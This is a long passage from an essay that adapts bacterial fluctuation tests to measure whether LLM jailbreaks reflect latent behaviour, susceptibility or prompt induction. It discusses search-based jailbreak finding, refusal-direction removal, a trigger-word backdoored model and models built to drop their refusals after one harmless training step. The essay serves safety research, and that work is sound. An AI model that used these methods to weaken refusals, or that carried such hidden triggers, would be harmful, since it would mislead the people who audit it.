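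Odds of two or three to one are weak evidence, and they depend partly on which rates the analyst considers plausible. No data set could rule out the combined model entirely, because it allows induced rates too small to detect. The counts can, however, put an upper limit on the induced share, and that limit seems to be low in both experiments.

Luria and Delbrück had no practical way to make this comparison. They framed the problem as a choice between explanations, and they had formulas for the mean and variance of the counts but not for the full distribution, which Lea and Coulson first derived in 1949. They could show that the variance was far too large for b2, but not how well a mixture would fit. To make the comparison, Holmes and colleagues needed about 50 billion simulated cultures and a statistical penalty for the mixture's extra rate.

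### Mutants that appeared after selection

The 1943 experiment also could not have detected mutations that arose in response to the virus, however common they were, because the virus kills sensitive cells quickly. Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, pointed out that resistance to a phage appears only several generations after the DNA changes, so a cell that mutated in response to the virus would die before the mutation could help it. Luria and Delbrück had considered a delay of this kind between mutation and resistance and rejected it.

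Cairns and his co-workers used a selection that does not kill. They spread *E. coli* that could not use lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Cells that regained the ability formed colonies, while the others survived without growing and still had time to mutate.

They also worked out how mutant counts should be distributed when the origins are mixed. Mutations during earlier growth would produce occasional jackpots. Mutations on the plates would add a Poisson-distributed number of mutants to every culture, so few cultures would have very low counts. The results from 60 cultures of each of two strains resembled this mixture. They fitted an average of 1.6 mutations per culture during growth in both strains, plus an average of two mutants per culture arising on the plates in one strain and seven in the other.

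The timing supported the same conclusion. When lactose was present from the start, the plates averaged 20 colonies after two days and then gained about eight a day. Adding the lactose one or three days late delayed the colonies by the same number of days. Mutants resistant to the amino acid valine had no advantage on these plates, and they did not accumulate in the meantime. Cairns and colleagues suggested that cells may have "mechanisms for choosing which mutations will occur".

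In *Mutation and selection in bacterial populations*, Lenski, Slatkin and Ayala (1989) showed that ordinary random mutation could produce nearly the same counts as a mixture of origins. If mutants grow more slowly than other cells before plating, early mutations leave smaller clones and the variance falls. With 2.8 mutations per culture and mutants growing at 75% of the normal rate, the predicted distribution was almost identical to the mixture fitted to the first strain. For the second strain, 5.6 mutations per culture and a growth rate of 60% gave about as close a match.

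Their other alternative involved two mutations. The first lets a cell grow slowly on the plate, forming a colony too small to see. The second occurs in one of that cell's many descendants and allows fast growth. This also explains why visible colonies keep appearing for days.

Lenski and colleagues proposed experiments to distinguish between the explanations. One was to measure the growth rates directly. Another was to recover cells from old plates, grow them for 40 to 60 generations without selection, and repeat the fluctuation test. Cells that had inherited a first mutation would still produce extra mutants, while a temporary effect of the plates would have worn off.

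Later work favoured random mutation. *Death and population dynamics affect mutation rate estimates and evolvability under stress* (Frenoy and Bonhoeffer, 2018) describes two competing explanations. One is that starvation raises the mutation rate. The other is gene amplification, in which a cell acquires many copies of a lactose gene that barely works. The extra copies let the cell grow a little and give a repairing mutation more places to occur. In both explanations, mutations arise whether or not they are useful.

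The two explanations may describe separate events. In this system, cells that regain the ability to use lactose carry either a compensating mutation or more than 20 times the usual number of copies of the gene. Hastings, Slack and colleagues (2004) argue in *Adaptive Amplification and Point Mutation Are Independent Mechanisms* that amplification is not a step towards the mutation. Amplification also need not be a response to stress, since *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) reports that it arose before selection in another bacterium.

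The lactose plates resemble a jailbreak experiment that lets a conversation continue after a refusal. A late success may reflect a disposition present at the start or result from the earlier attempts, and a count taken at the end combines both kinds.

### Resistance that comes from the virus

CRISPR-Cas immunity is a clear case of acquired and inherited resistance. A bacterium with this system can store a short piece of a virus's DNA in its own genome and use it to recognise the same virus later and cut its DNA. Its descendants inherit the stored piece. The encounter with the virus supplies something the cell did not have before, as b2 requires.

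Greenspan and Kukan cite an estimate that only about half of bacteria have such a system. In a strain that has one, a fluctuation test could find survivors of both kinds. Some would have mutations that stop the virus from attaching, and these would include jackpots. Others would have stored viral DNA, and their numbers would be roughly Poisson if each cell acquired it independently. The jackpots would dominate the variance and hide the acquired immunity. A microbiologist would have to examine the survivors to separate the two groups, for example by checking whether the virus still attaches to them.

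The nearest equivalent for a language model is a prompt that contains the harmful information itself, although the model does not keep that information after the conversation ends.

### States that fade

Some traits exist before exposure and pass to a cell's descendants, but only for a few generations. *Probing transient memory of cellular states using single-cell lineages* (Singh and Saint-Antoine, 2023) reviews a version of the fluctuation test for these reversible states. In one experiment it describes, Shaffer and colleagues grew single melanoma cells into colonies for a few weeks, then treated the colonies with the cancer drug vemurafenib.

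The variance in the number of surviving cells was about 10 to 25 times the mean. This is too high if the drug induced survival independently in each cell, and orders of magnitude too low if survival came from a permanent mutation. It fits a model of latent but temporary tolerance, in which about one cell in a thousand is drug-tolerant before treatment and its lineage stays tolerant for five to eight generations.

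The simplest formula for such a state assumes that cells enter it at rate k₁ and leave it at rate k₂. Let f be the long-run fraction of cells in the state. If each colony starts from one randomly chosen cell, the fraction of its cells in the state at time t varies between colonies according to

(standard deviation ÷ mean)² = [(1 − f)/f] × e^(−2(k₁ + k₂)t)

Each colony starts as a single cell that is either in the state or not. As the colony grows, its composition depends less and less on that first cell. With f at 10% and the two rates adding up to 0.2 per generation, the standard deviation across colonies is three times the mean at the start, 0.41 times the mean after ten generations and 0.05 times after 20. The formula underestimates the variation because it ignores randomness in growth and switching. Singh and Saint-Antoine give more accurate versions.

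The fading can itself be evidence. Colonies of cells carrying dormant HIV differed widely in how many cells reactivated the virus when tested after five weeks of growth. By ten weeks, the differences had shrunk to the level of a control made from random groups of cells. Rare permanent mutations would instead make the variance between colonies grow with time.

Biologists have extended the method to thousands of genes at once. MemorySeq measures gene activity in many colonies to find genes that vary more between colonies than between random groups of cells. *Heritable single-cell gene expression states shape functional variability in innate immune responses* (2026) reports more than 300 heritable genes found this way. In the melanoma work, researchers confirmed the inferred states directly by watching single cells switch under a microscope and by showing that cells with high activity of the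 relevant genes tolerated the drug better and then slowly returned to normal. *Disrupting cellular memory to overcome drug resistance* (2023) tracks the same switching with genetic barcodes.

Bacteria have comparable states. Persisters are rare cells that survive a lethal dose of antibiotic without a resistance mutation. *Gram-positive bacteria are primed for surviving lethal doses of antibiotics* (2024) applies a modified fluctuation test to them.

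A low variance is harder to interpret than a high one. If cells switch quickly, every colony soon has the same mixture of states, and the counts look as if the treatment had induced the trait. A permanent change can also produce low variance if it is common enough. In Pan and colleagues' model for DNA repair, if each cell has a 10% chance of converting at each division, then after ten divisions from a single cell the mean number of converted cells is 667 and the variance is about 15,900. If the chance is 60%, nearly all 1,024 cells have converted and the variance is only 0.29.

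### Why a conversation is more like a reversible state

A susceptibility that develops during a conversation is more like the melanoma cells' temporary tolerance than a mutation, because later turns can weaken it and a new conversation starts without it. A change acquired in training is closer to a mutation.

The formula for reversible states could be used to measure how long such a susceptibility lasts, although nobody seems to have tried this. An experimenter could make 100 copies of each conversation history and let each copy continue separately for several harmless turns before sending the jailbreak message. Suppose being in the susceptible state fully determines whether the jailbreak works, and the rates of entering and leaving that state add up to 0.1 per turn. The intraclass correlation ρ between copies of one history would be 1 with no extra turns, 0.37 after five, 0.14 after ten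 and 0.02 after 20.

If the correlation stayed high after 20 turns, the history would have had a lasting effect. In real conversations the correlation may not change smoothly from turn to turn, because the early text usually stays in the model's input and a later message can make it relevant again. The added turns should be the same for every history, or they will introduce other differences.

### Two origins in one experiment

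Russo, Pompei and colleagues (2022), in *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate*, found both kinds of origin in the same colorectal cancer cells. They first studied persisters, cancer cells that tolerate a drug without a genetic change. After three weeks of treatment, the number of persisters per well, across more than 400 wells, followed a Poisson distribution, which suggests that the drug induced the persister state.

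Fast switching before treatment could give the same distribution, so the counts alone would not show whether the drug induced the persisters. But the researchers also tracked how quickly the treated cells died. Their model fitted these curves best with no persisters at the start, and fitted poorly with a starting fraction of even 10%. Together, the counts and death curves make a stronger case for drug induction, although a small number of persisters may have existed before treatment.

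They then looked for permanent resistance in 1,920 wells per cell line. The cells grew without the drug for about eight generations, reaching around 20,000 per well, and were then kept on it for months. A few resistant colonies appeared within four weeks, and the researchers attributed these to mutations that had occurred before treatment. Others appeared after ten weeks or more, in wells where only persisters had survived. Based on simulations, these were unlikely to have come from mutants that existed before treatment.

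Russo and colleagues used the number of late colonies to estimate that the mutation rate was 7 to 50 times higher in persisters than in untreated cells. So some resistance preceded the drug, and some came from mutations in cells that the drug had pushed into a different state. The time at which colonies appeared distinguished these two origins, which a single total for each well would have combined.

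### When several models fit equally well

Even a correct model of a mixture may be impossible to identify from counts. *Estimating mutation rates under heterogeneous stress responses* (Lansch-Justen, El Karoui and Alexander, 2024) tested this with simulated bacteria. In its main model, stress makes some cells switch on a response that raises their mutation rate and slows their division. In the alternative model, stress affects every cell equally.

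They generated data from the first model, using 50 cultures with stress and 50 without, and checked whether standard statistical criteria would select it. When the responding cells mutated 100 times faster than the others and did not divide, the criteria chose the correct model about 75% of the time. When those cells divided at an intermediate rate, the criteria did not clearly favour any one model in about half of the simulated experiments. When the responding cells mutated only 10 times faster, the criteria chose correctly only about 25% of the time, even in the most favourable case.

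The wrong model often fitted well with a slow growth rate for mutants under stress, although the simulated mutants did not grow slowly. Lenski and colleagues had used slow growth to explain Cairns's data, but here that explanation was false. Lansch-Justen and colleagues conclude that separate experiments are necessary, such as measuring mutant growth or observing the stress response in single cells.

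The wrong model still estimated the average mutation rate accurately. A jailbreak experiment could similarly give a reliable overall jailbreak rate without showing what share came from each origin.

### What each combination leaves open

To interpret the variance, it also helps to measure the baseline rate in the finished units and to test whether their shared ancestor produces jailbreaks when given the same jailbreak prompt. The ancestor of trained copies is the checkpoint they split from, and a fresh conversation serves the same purpose for conversation histories.

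In the table, "high" variance means variance clearly above that of the same-unit control, and a "negligible" baseline is one below a threshold the experimenter set in advance.

| Variance between units | Baseline rate | Ancestor with the jailbreak prompt | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Measurable | Jailbreaks | Latent behaviour, alone or mixed with latent susceptibility, prompt-induced behaviour or both |
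| High | Measurable | No jailbreaks | Latent behaviour that arose after the split, alone or in a mixture |
| High | Negligible | Jailbreaks | Latent susceptibility that some units gained or lost after the split, alone or mixed with prompt-induced behaviour |
| High | Negligible | No jailbreaks | Latent susceptibility that arose in some units after the split, possibly mixed with prompt-induced behaviour |
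| Low | Measurable | Jailbreaks | Latent behaviour shared by all units, alone or in a mixture |
| Low | Measurable | No jailbreaks | Latent behaviour that all units acquired after the split, alone or in a mixture |
| Low | Negligible | Jailbreaks | Latent susceptibility shared by all units, prompt-induced behaviour, or a mixture |
| Low | Negligible | No jailbreaks | Latent susceptibility that all units acquired after the split, prompt-induced behaviour that needs an ability they acquired then, or a mixture |

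A mixture remains possible in every row. A measurable baseline proves that some latent behaviour exists, but not that it accounts for most of the jailbreaks. If plain requests succeed 0.1% of the time and the jailbreak prompt succeeds 20% of the time, the baseline explains very little of the 20%. If the units with a high baseline are not the ones with the most jailbreaks, differences in susceptibility better explain the variance.

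The fourth row is closest to Luria's result. Even in that row, "latent susceptibility" covers any lasting difference that makes the prompt work better on some units, including a general tendency to follow long instructions. The number of empty units sets an upper limit on how much a shared, prompt-induced component could contribute.

A variance only moderately above the control counts as high in the table, but it could come from a fading state, a mixture of origins or small differences among all the units. Repeating the test could help identify a fading state, either after more harmless turns if the units are conversation histories or on later checkpoints if they are trained copies.

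Experimenters will probably see the seventh row most often, because copies of a released model share almost all of their training. That result rules out only latent behaviour above the chosen threshold. To narrow it further, experimenters would have to split the copies earlier in training or examine the model directly.

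## Checking the answer with direct tests

Within a decade of the 1943 paper, biologists no longer had to rely on variance. Two simpler experiments had shown that resistant bacteria were already present, in families of related cells, before the virus arrived. Similar tests are possible for language models, and some are stronger than the originals because an experimenter can copy a model exactly and often compute how likely it is to write a given text.

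### Respreading and replica plating

In 1949 Howard Newcombe grew films of bacteria on agar plates and sprayed them with phage. On some plates, he respread the cells when he applied the phage. If the phage induces resistance in scattered individual cells, respreading should make no difference to the number of colonies. If the resistant cells already sit in families, each undisturbed family makes one colony, but respreading separates its members so that each makes its own. For example, five families of 50 resistant cells each would give five colonies on an undisturbed plate and about 250 on a respread one. Newcombe found many more colonies on the respread plates, in some cases about 50 times as many.

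Newcombe still had to infer the families from counts of exposed cells. Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, found a way to locate them. They pressed a plate of bacteria onto velveteen, which picked up cells without disturbing their arrangement, and then pressed the velveteen onto a series of plates coated with phage. At least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, appeared at matching positions on the different plates. If resistance had been induced separately on each plate, the colonies would have appeared at random positions.

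The Lederbergs then returned to the original plate, which had never been in contact with phage, and took cells from a matching position. These cells included many sensitive neighbours, so the first round raised the proportion of resistant cells only about a hundredfold. At that rate, four rounds raise it 100-million-fold, which was enough to produce pure resistant colonies. They did this twice and grew both lines for about 100 more generations without phage. All 886 colonies they then tested from one line were resistant, as were all 447 from the other.

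The method also worked for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin, although it took six rounds because the mutants were rarer. The streptomycin-resistant lines stayed sensitive to the phage and vice versa, so the handling had not caused the resistance.

This rules out b2 for these lines much more directly than a variance does, but it does not separate a from b1. The Lederbergs found the right positions by exposing copies to the virus, so cells with an inherited predisposition that turned into resistance on contact would have appeared at the same positions and passed the same final test. Separating the two requires a sign of resistance that is visible without the virus, such as the unusual colonies that Burnet picked out.

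### One step before selection and the rest after it

*Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* (2022) combines replica plating with a fluctuation test and a third method. The strain used can grow on benzoate only if it acquires extra copies of one group of genes. Colonies keep appearing on benzoate plates for weeks, which could mean that starvation causes the extra copies.

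The third method, a reconstruction experiment, tests whether a mutant was present from the start. The researchers took 25 mutants that had formed colonies after 4 to 21 days, mixed about 300 cells of each with 500 million ordinary cells, and plated them on benzoate again. The mutants formed colonies eight days sooner on average. If cells like these had been on the original plates from the first day, their colonies would have appeared sooner.

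Most cells that started with 15 copies formed colonies within four days, while most with three copies took at least 17 days and most with two took at least 27. A cell with a single duplication could therefore have been on the plate from the start and gained more copies as it slowly multiplied.

Replica plating confirmed this. Clusters of colonies appeared at the same position on all three benzoate copies of a plate. The researchers recovered cells from the matching positions on plates without benzoate and examined three of these groups. Each contained cells that probably carried a duplication, and the duplicated stretch of DNA was about as long as in the high-copy mutants from the same position.

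The fluctuation test gave these results after ten days:

| Source of the plates | Plates | Mean colonies | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 119 separate cultures | 119 | 1.95 | 10.13 | 5.2 |
| First large culture | 18 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Second large culture | 49 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 1.3 |
| Third large culture | 49 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

The large cultures are equivalent to Luria's control. Their low means make them a weak check on the plating, but none of their plates had more than two colonies, while two of the separate cultures had 17 and 19. The full distribution fell between the Luria-Delbrück and Poisson shapes. The researchers suggest this is because cells often lose a duplication, so all cultures drift towards the same proportion of cells with a duplication.

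The fluctuation test alone would have shown only that something heritable arose before selection. The reconstruction experiment showed that this was a predisposition rather than the full trait. The result is close to b1, although here selection seems to have favoured further random changes without causing them.

### What copying a model makes possible

The velveteen transferred only about 1% to 9% of the cells to each new plate, whereas a model or a conversation history can be copied in full. Testing any number of jailbreak prompts on the copies leaves the original unchanged.

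An experimenter can therefore do what the Lederbergs did. The jailbreak counts show which trained copy or conversation history is affected, and the experimenter can then examine the saved original without the jailbreak prompt. The first test below needs only the ability to send prompts, and the later ones need token probabilities, earlier checkpoints or the weights.

### Plain requests

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an open chat model from 2023, in their original wording with no jailbreak. They sampled 100 answers to each request at a temperature of 0.8. A model judge rated at least one answer a success for 50% of the requests. The figure was 100% with keyword matching and 80% with a trained classifier, but some of the answers were incoherent text that merely contained words from the request. The researchers estimated about 42% from their own informal reading.

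In their main benchmark, with one answer per request, all three judges had found no successes. The two results are compatible. If every answer had a 0.7% chance of success, about half of the requests would have at least one success in 100 answers, and 50 single answers would contain none about 70% of the time. The true rates surely differ between requests, so 0.7% is not an estimate of any of them. But the example shows that a benchmark that samples one answer per request can easily report a baseline of zero even when many of the requests would succeed within 100 answers.

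The same arithmetic applies to the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of safe answers would report success on half of the requests even if the model never complied. The informal reading makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole result.

A confirmed success with a plain request shows latent behaviour for that request at those settings. It does not show that a jailbreak prompt works by making the same behaviour more common, since the prompt may also bring out or supply something else. If no plain request succeeds, latent susceptibility, prompt-induced behaviour, and latent behaviour too rare to detect with that number of answers all remain possible. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving plain requests the same settings and number of attempts as the attack. Otherwise, some of the attack's apparent effect may come from its extra attempts.

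### Computing probabilities instead of waiting

When the software reports token probabilities, an experimenter can calculate how likely a rare response is without waiting for it to appear. The probability of a particular text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. A single pass through the model gives all the token probabilities, even for a text that would appear on average once in a trillion samples.

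*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a sampled response to it shows a given behaviour. Most of the paper's experiments on misuse approximate this with the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That probability is fast to compute but leaves out every other way of conveying the same information, so it can be far below the chance of a harmful response.

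Even an ordinary response has a tiny probability if it is long. If each token of a 200-token response has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. A tiny probability for one response to the plain request is therefore no evidence that the behaviour is absent. Comparing it with the probability of the same response under the jailbreak prompt is more useful.

A standard technique called importance sampling turns this comparison into an estimate of the baseline rate. Jones and colleagues suggest the technique as a cheaper way to find elicitation probabilities. For a suspected latent jailbreak, the experimenter could sample responses *r* with the jailbreak prompt and calculate

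*p*₀ ≈ average of J(*r*) × P(*r* | plain request)/P(*r* | jailbreak prompt)

where J(*r*) is 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. Each jailbreak then counts in proportion to how much less likely, or more likely, it would have been after the plain request.

A high estimate is good evidence of latent behaviour. The estimate cannot be negative and its expected value is at most the true rate, so it will exceed 20 times the true rate no more than 5% of the time. There is no similar limit on how far it can fall below the true rate. If the plain request leads to harmful responses that the jailbreak prompt hardly ever produces, the sample will probably miss them and the estimate will be too low. A low estimate therefore doesn't rule out any of the three explanations.

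Jones and colleagues address a different problem, predicting the worst query in a large set from a small sample. They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Among the highest-scoring queries, the logarithm of the fraction that score above ψ tends to fall linearly as ψ rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The forecasting method was tested on Claude models with queries that another model had written to draw out information about 19 dangerous substances. The method used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

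Forecasts from adversarial queries don't show where a jailbreak came from. But the same method, applied to many wordings of a plain request, could estimate how high the baseline rate gets for the worst wording. A high forecast would be a reason to look for latent behaviour that nobody has observed. A low forecast would hold only if the linear trend continues beyond the data, and it still wouldn't distinguish susceptibility from induction.

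### Searching for a jailbreak response

An experimenter can also search the possible responses instead of sampling them. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues define the jailbreak oracle problem as deciding whether, for a given model, prompt, sampling settings and judge, there is a response that the judge labels a jailbreak and whose probability is above a threshold. Because longer texts are always less likely, the threshold is set to a chosen fraction ε of the average probability of responses of the same length.

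The BOA system first samples ten responses in the ordinary way. If none is a jailbreak, it searches the tree of possible next tokens, starting with the branches that a scoring model rates as most promising. It spends up to ten minutes on each prompt.

With ε at one in 10,000, BOA found jailbreak responses to 24% of 128 plain harmful requests on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens found them for 12%. If the judge is right, a response that the search finds proves that the model can produce it without a jailbreak prompt.

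A search that fails to find a jailbreak is usually inconclusive. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search ran out of time on 70% of the 128 requests and finished without finding a jailbreak on only eight. On the 70-billion-parameter version, it finished without finding one on 58.

Neither outcome of the search measures a jailbreak rate. Lin and colleagues say an ε of one in 10,000 corresponds to jailbreaks that might appear once in 10,000 responses, but the threshold applies to one exact text and is relative to other texts that are also very unlikely. If a typical 100-token response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the search accepts a jailbreak with a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Conversely, a million different harmful responses with a probability of 10⁻⁸ each would add up to a 1% jailbreak rate, but a completed search could miss them all if each fell below the threshold. The search is a good way to find examples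 of latent behaviour, but measuring its rate requires sampling or importance sampling.

The search is more informative when the experimenter runs it both with and without the attack. On Qwen 3, BOA found jailbreaks for 21% of plain requests and 47% of prompts generated by an automated attack. The extra 26 percentage points are only candidates for latent susceptibility or prompt-induced behaviour, because a plain-request search that runs out of time may have missed a jailbreak.

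The result also depends on the sampling settings. For 30 of the 128 requests, BOA found no jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B at the default settings but found one when the software sampled tokens differently.

### Comparing a model with its earlier checkpoints

If the developer has saved checkpoints, an experimenter can find out when a behaviour first reached a measurable rate. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* gives an example in which OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, received one mildly harmful request to say something hurtful about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples taken before a final stage of reinforcement learning, but complied in one sample out of 100 by the end of that stage.

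The 50,000 refusals rule out a rate above about one in 17,000 with 95% confidence, so the rate must have risen at least 170-fold during training. The behaviour was either absent or too rare to detect at the start of the stage, but by the end it was latent in the sense used here, because the request involved no jailbreak.

Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, also tried to detect the change early. The method works on the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before the software converts them to probabilities:

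amplified score = later score + α × (later score − earlier score)

At a temperature of 1, amplifying the scores multiplies each token's later probability by (later probability ÷ earlier probability)^α, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. With α at 20, a token whose probability rose by 10% during training has its later probability multiplied by about 6.7 before rescaling. The amplified model therefore does more of whatever training had begun to make it do.

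After 5% of the training stage, the model still refused in all of 50,000 ordinary samples. With amplified scores, it complied in one out of 25. This is not a jailbreak rate, and Goodfire says the method detects behaviours but overestimates how common they are. Amplifying the effect of an unrelated training run would be a useful control, because a large α might weaken refusals whatever the training had taught.

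Another of Goodfire's experiments comes closer to testing latent susceptibility. It used a model deliberately trained to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. On ordinary prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one in 5,000 samples, and amplification raised this to one in 50. The method thus revealed the triggered response without requiring the experimenter to know the trigger. However, it worked only because the model occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, and Goodfire notes that a perfect version of such a model would never do so.

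To find when a model became susceptible to a jailbreak, an experimenter can send the jailbreak prompt to each checkpoint. If the prompt fails at one checkpoint and works at the next, the training between them made the model susceptible or gave it an ability that the prompt needs. If the prompt works equally well on every checkpoint, cross-tuning could help locate any earlier cause.

### One harmless training step

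All of these tests depend on what a model writes, or could write, with its current weights. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of inputs and outputs can guarantee how a model will behave after its next training step, even with unlimited queries and harmless training data.

For example, suppose a model multiplies a number by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂. It returns the number unchanged whether both weights are 1 or *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1, so you can't distinguish the two versions by their outputs. But a small training step changes the product *w*₁*w*₂ in proportion to *w*₁² + *w*₂², which is 2 in the first version and 100.01 in the second. The same step on the same data therefore changes the product about 50 times as much in the second version.

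In a real network, the weights are matrices. Bakman and colleagues replace W₂W₁ with (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁), where A is any invertible matrix. The matrix A cancels out of the output but not out of the training update, so it can control the direction of the change as well as its size. They prove that, under mild conditions, someone can choose A so that one training step on any given data set makes the model produce a chosen forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs that can be hidden this way grows with the number of hidden parameters.

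They also built language models with this property using a different method, training Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to refuse harmful requests with their current weights but comply after one training step on 32 ordinary instruction examples. For one set of harmful requests, the table gives the share of responses that an automatic judge classified as safe.

| When tested | Original Llama | Llama trained to be fragile |
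|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 97.5% | 95.4% |
| After a step on the 32 examples used in training | 97.3% | 8.5% |
| After a step on other examples from the same collection | 97.3% | 9.4% |
| After a step on a different instruction collection | 98.7% | 22.3% |
| After a step on mathematics problems | 97.5% | 92.3% |

The original model barely changed, which suggests that ordinary safety training does not usually leave a model this fragile. Bakman and colleagues created the weakness on purpose and left open whether it ever arises naturally. Their fragile models also do not exactly match the originals, so a thorough enough test might find a difference before the step.

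The result still matters for experiments on trained copies, because it shows that fine-tuning need not have created the propensity for jailbreaks, even when a checkpoint gives none and every fine-tuned copy does. The fragile Llama checkpoint already had the propensity, and fine-tuning on harmless data only released it. This hidden state is not latent behaviour or latent susceptibility as defined here, since both concern what a model does with its present weights, which no prompt changes.

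One remedy is to copy the checkpoint, train the copy for one step on harmless data and send it the prompts again. A sudden rise in jailbreaks would show that the checkpoint was already primed. No rise would be weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the weakness may respond only to certain kinds of data, as the mathematics row shows.

### Looking inside the model

Bakman and colleagues conclude that a guarantee has to come from the weights, the method of updating them or the behaviour after an update. Inspecting the weights is the hardest option because researchers first have to know what to look for. In the matrix construction, the activations between the two layers change from W₁x to AW₁x, so the model differs internally even though every output is the same. Bakman and colleagues leave methods for detecting such differences to future work.

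Researchers have a better idea of what to look for in ordinary refusals. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, a fixed pattern that researchers can add or remove. Removing it tended to make the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies, such as *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* on reasoning models, track such signals through a response.

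Removing the refusal direction from a copy of the model could help separate latent susceptibility from prompt-induced behaviour, which the variance cannot do. The experimenter sends the altered copy the plain request, without the jailbreak prompt. If the copy gives the same detailed content that the jailbreak prompt had produced, the prompt did not need to supply it, and latent susceptibility is the better explanation. If the copy complies but gives a vague or wrong answer, the prompt probably contributed the missing content. The test is not conclusive, because removing a direction can damage other abilities, so the copy may fail at something the original could do.

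Signals of harmfulness, like those in *Any-Depth Alignment*, provide separate evidence of how a jailbreak prompt works. If the prompt weakens the refusal signal but leaves the harmfulness signal intact, it has probably disabled refusal. If it weakens both, it may have disguised the request. Either effect would fit latent susceptibility, so the harmfulness signal is weaker evidence of when the susceptibility arose.

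To investigate the timing, researchers have to look at the model before the suspected training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* claims in its title that narrow fine-tuning draws on persona features the model already had, meaning internal patterns associated with a kind of character. Zhang and colleagues found that activations before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would later get bad answers, which also suggests a pre-existing basis. But a feature can exist beforehand without being a sufficient cause, as a duplication did in *Acinetobacter*, and failing to find one may only mean that the researchers looked for the wrong pattern.

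A fluctuation test on trained copies could make this search easier because it would produce copies with the same ancestor and training data, only some of which give jailbreaks. Researchers could look for an internal difference between the two groups, remove it from an affected copy and add it to an unaffected one. If removing it stopped the jailbreaks and adding it caused them, they would have identified the inherited change. They could then look for that change in earlier checkpoints of the affected copies without sending any jailbreak prompts.
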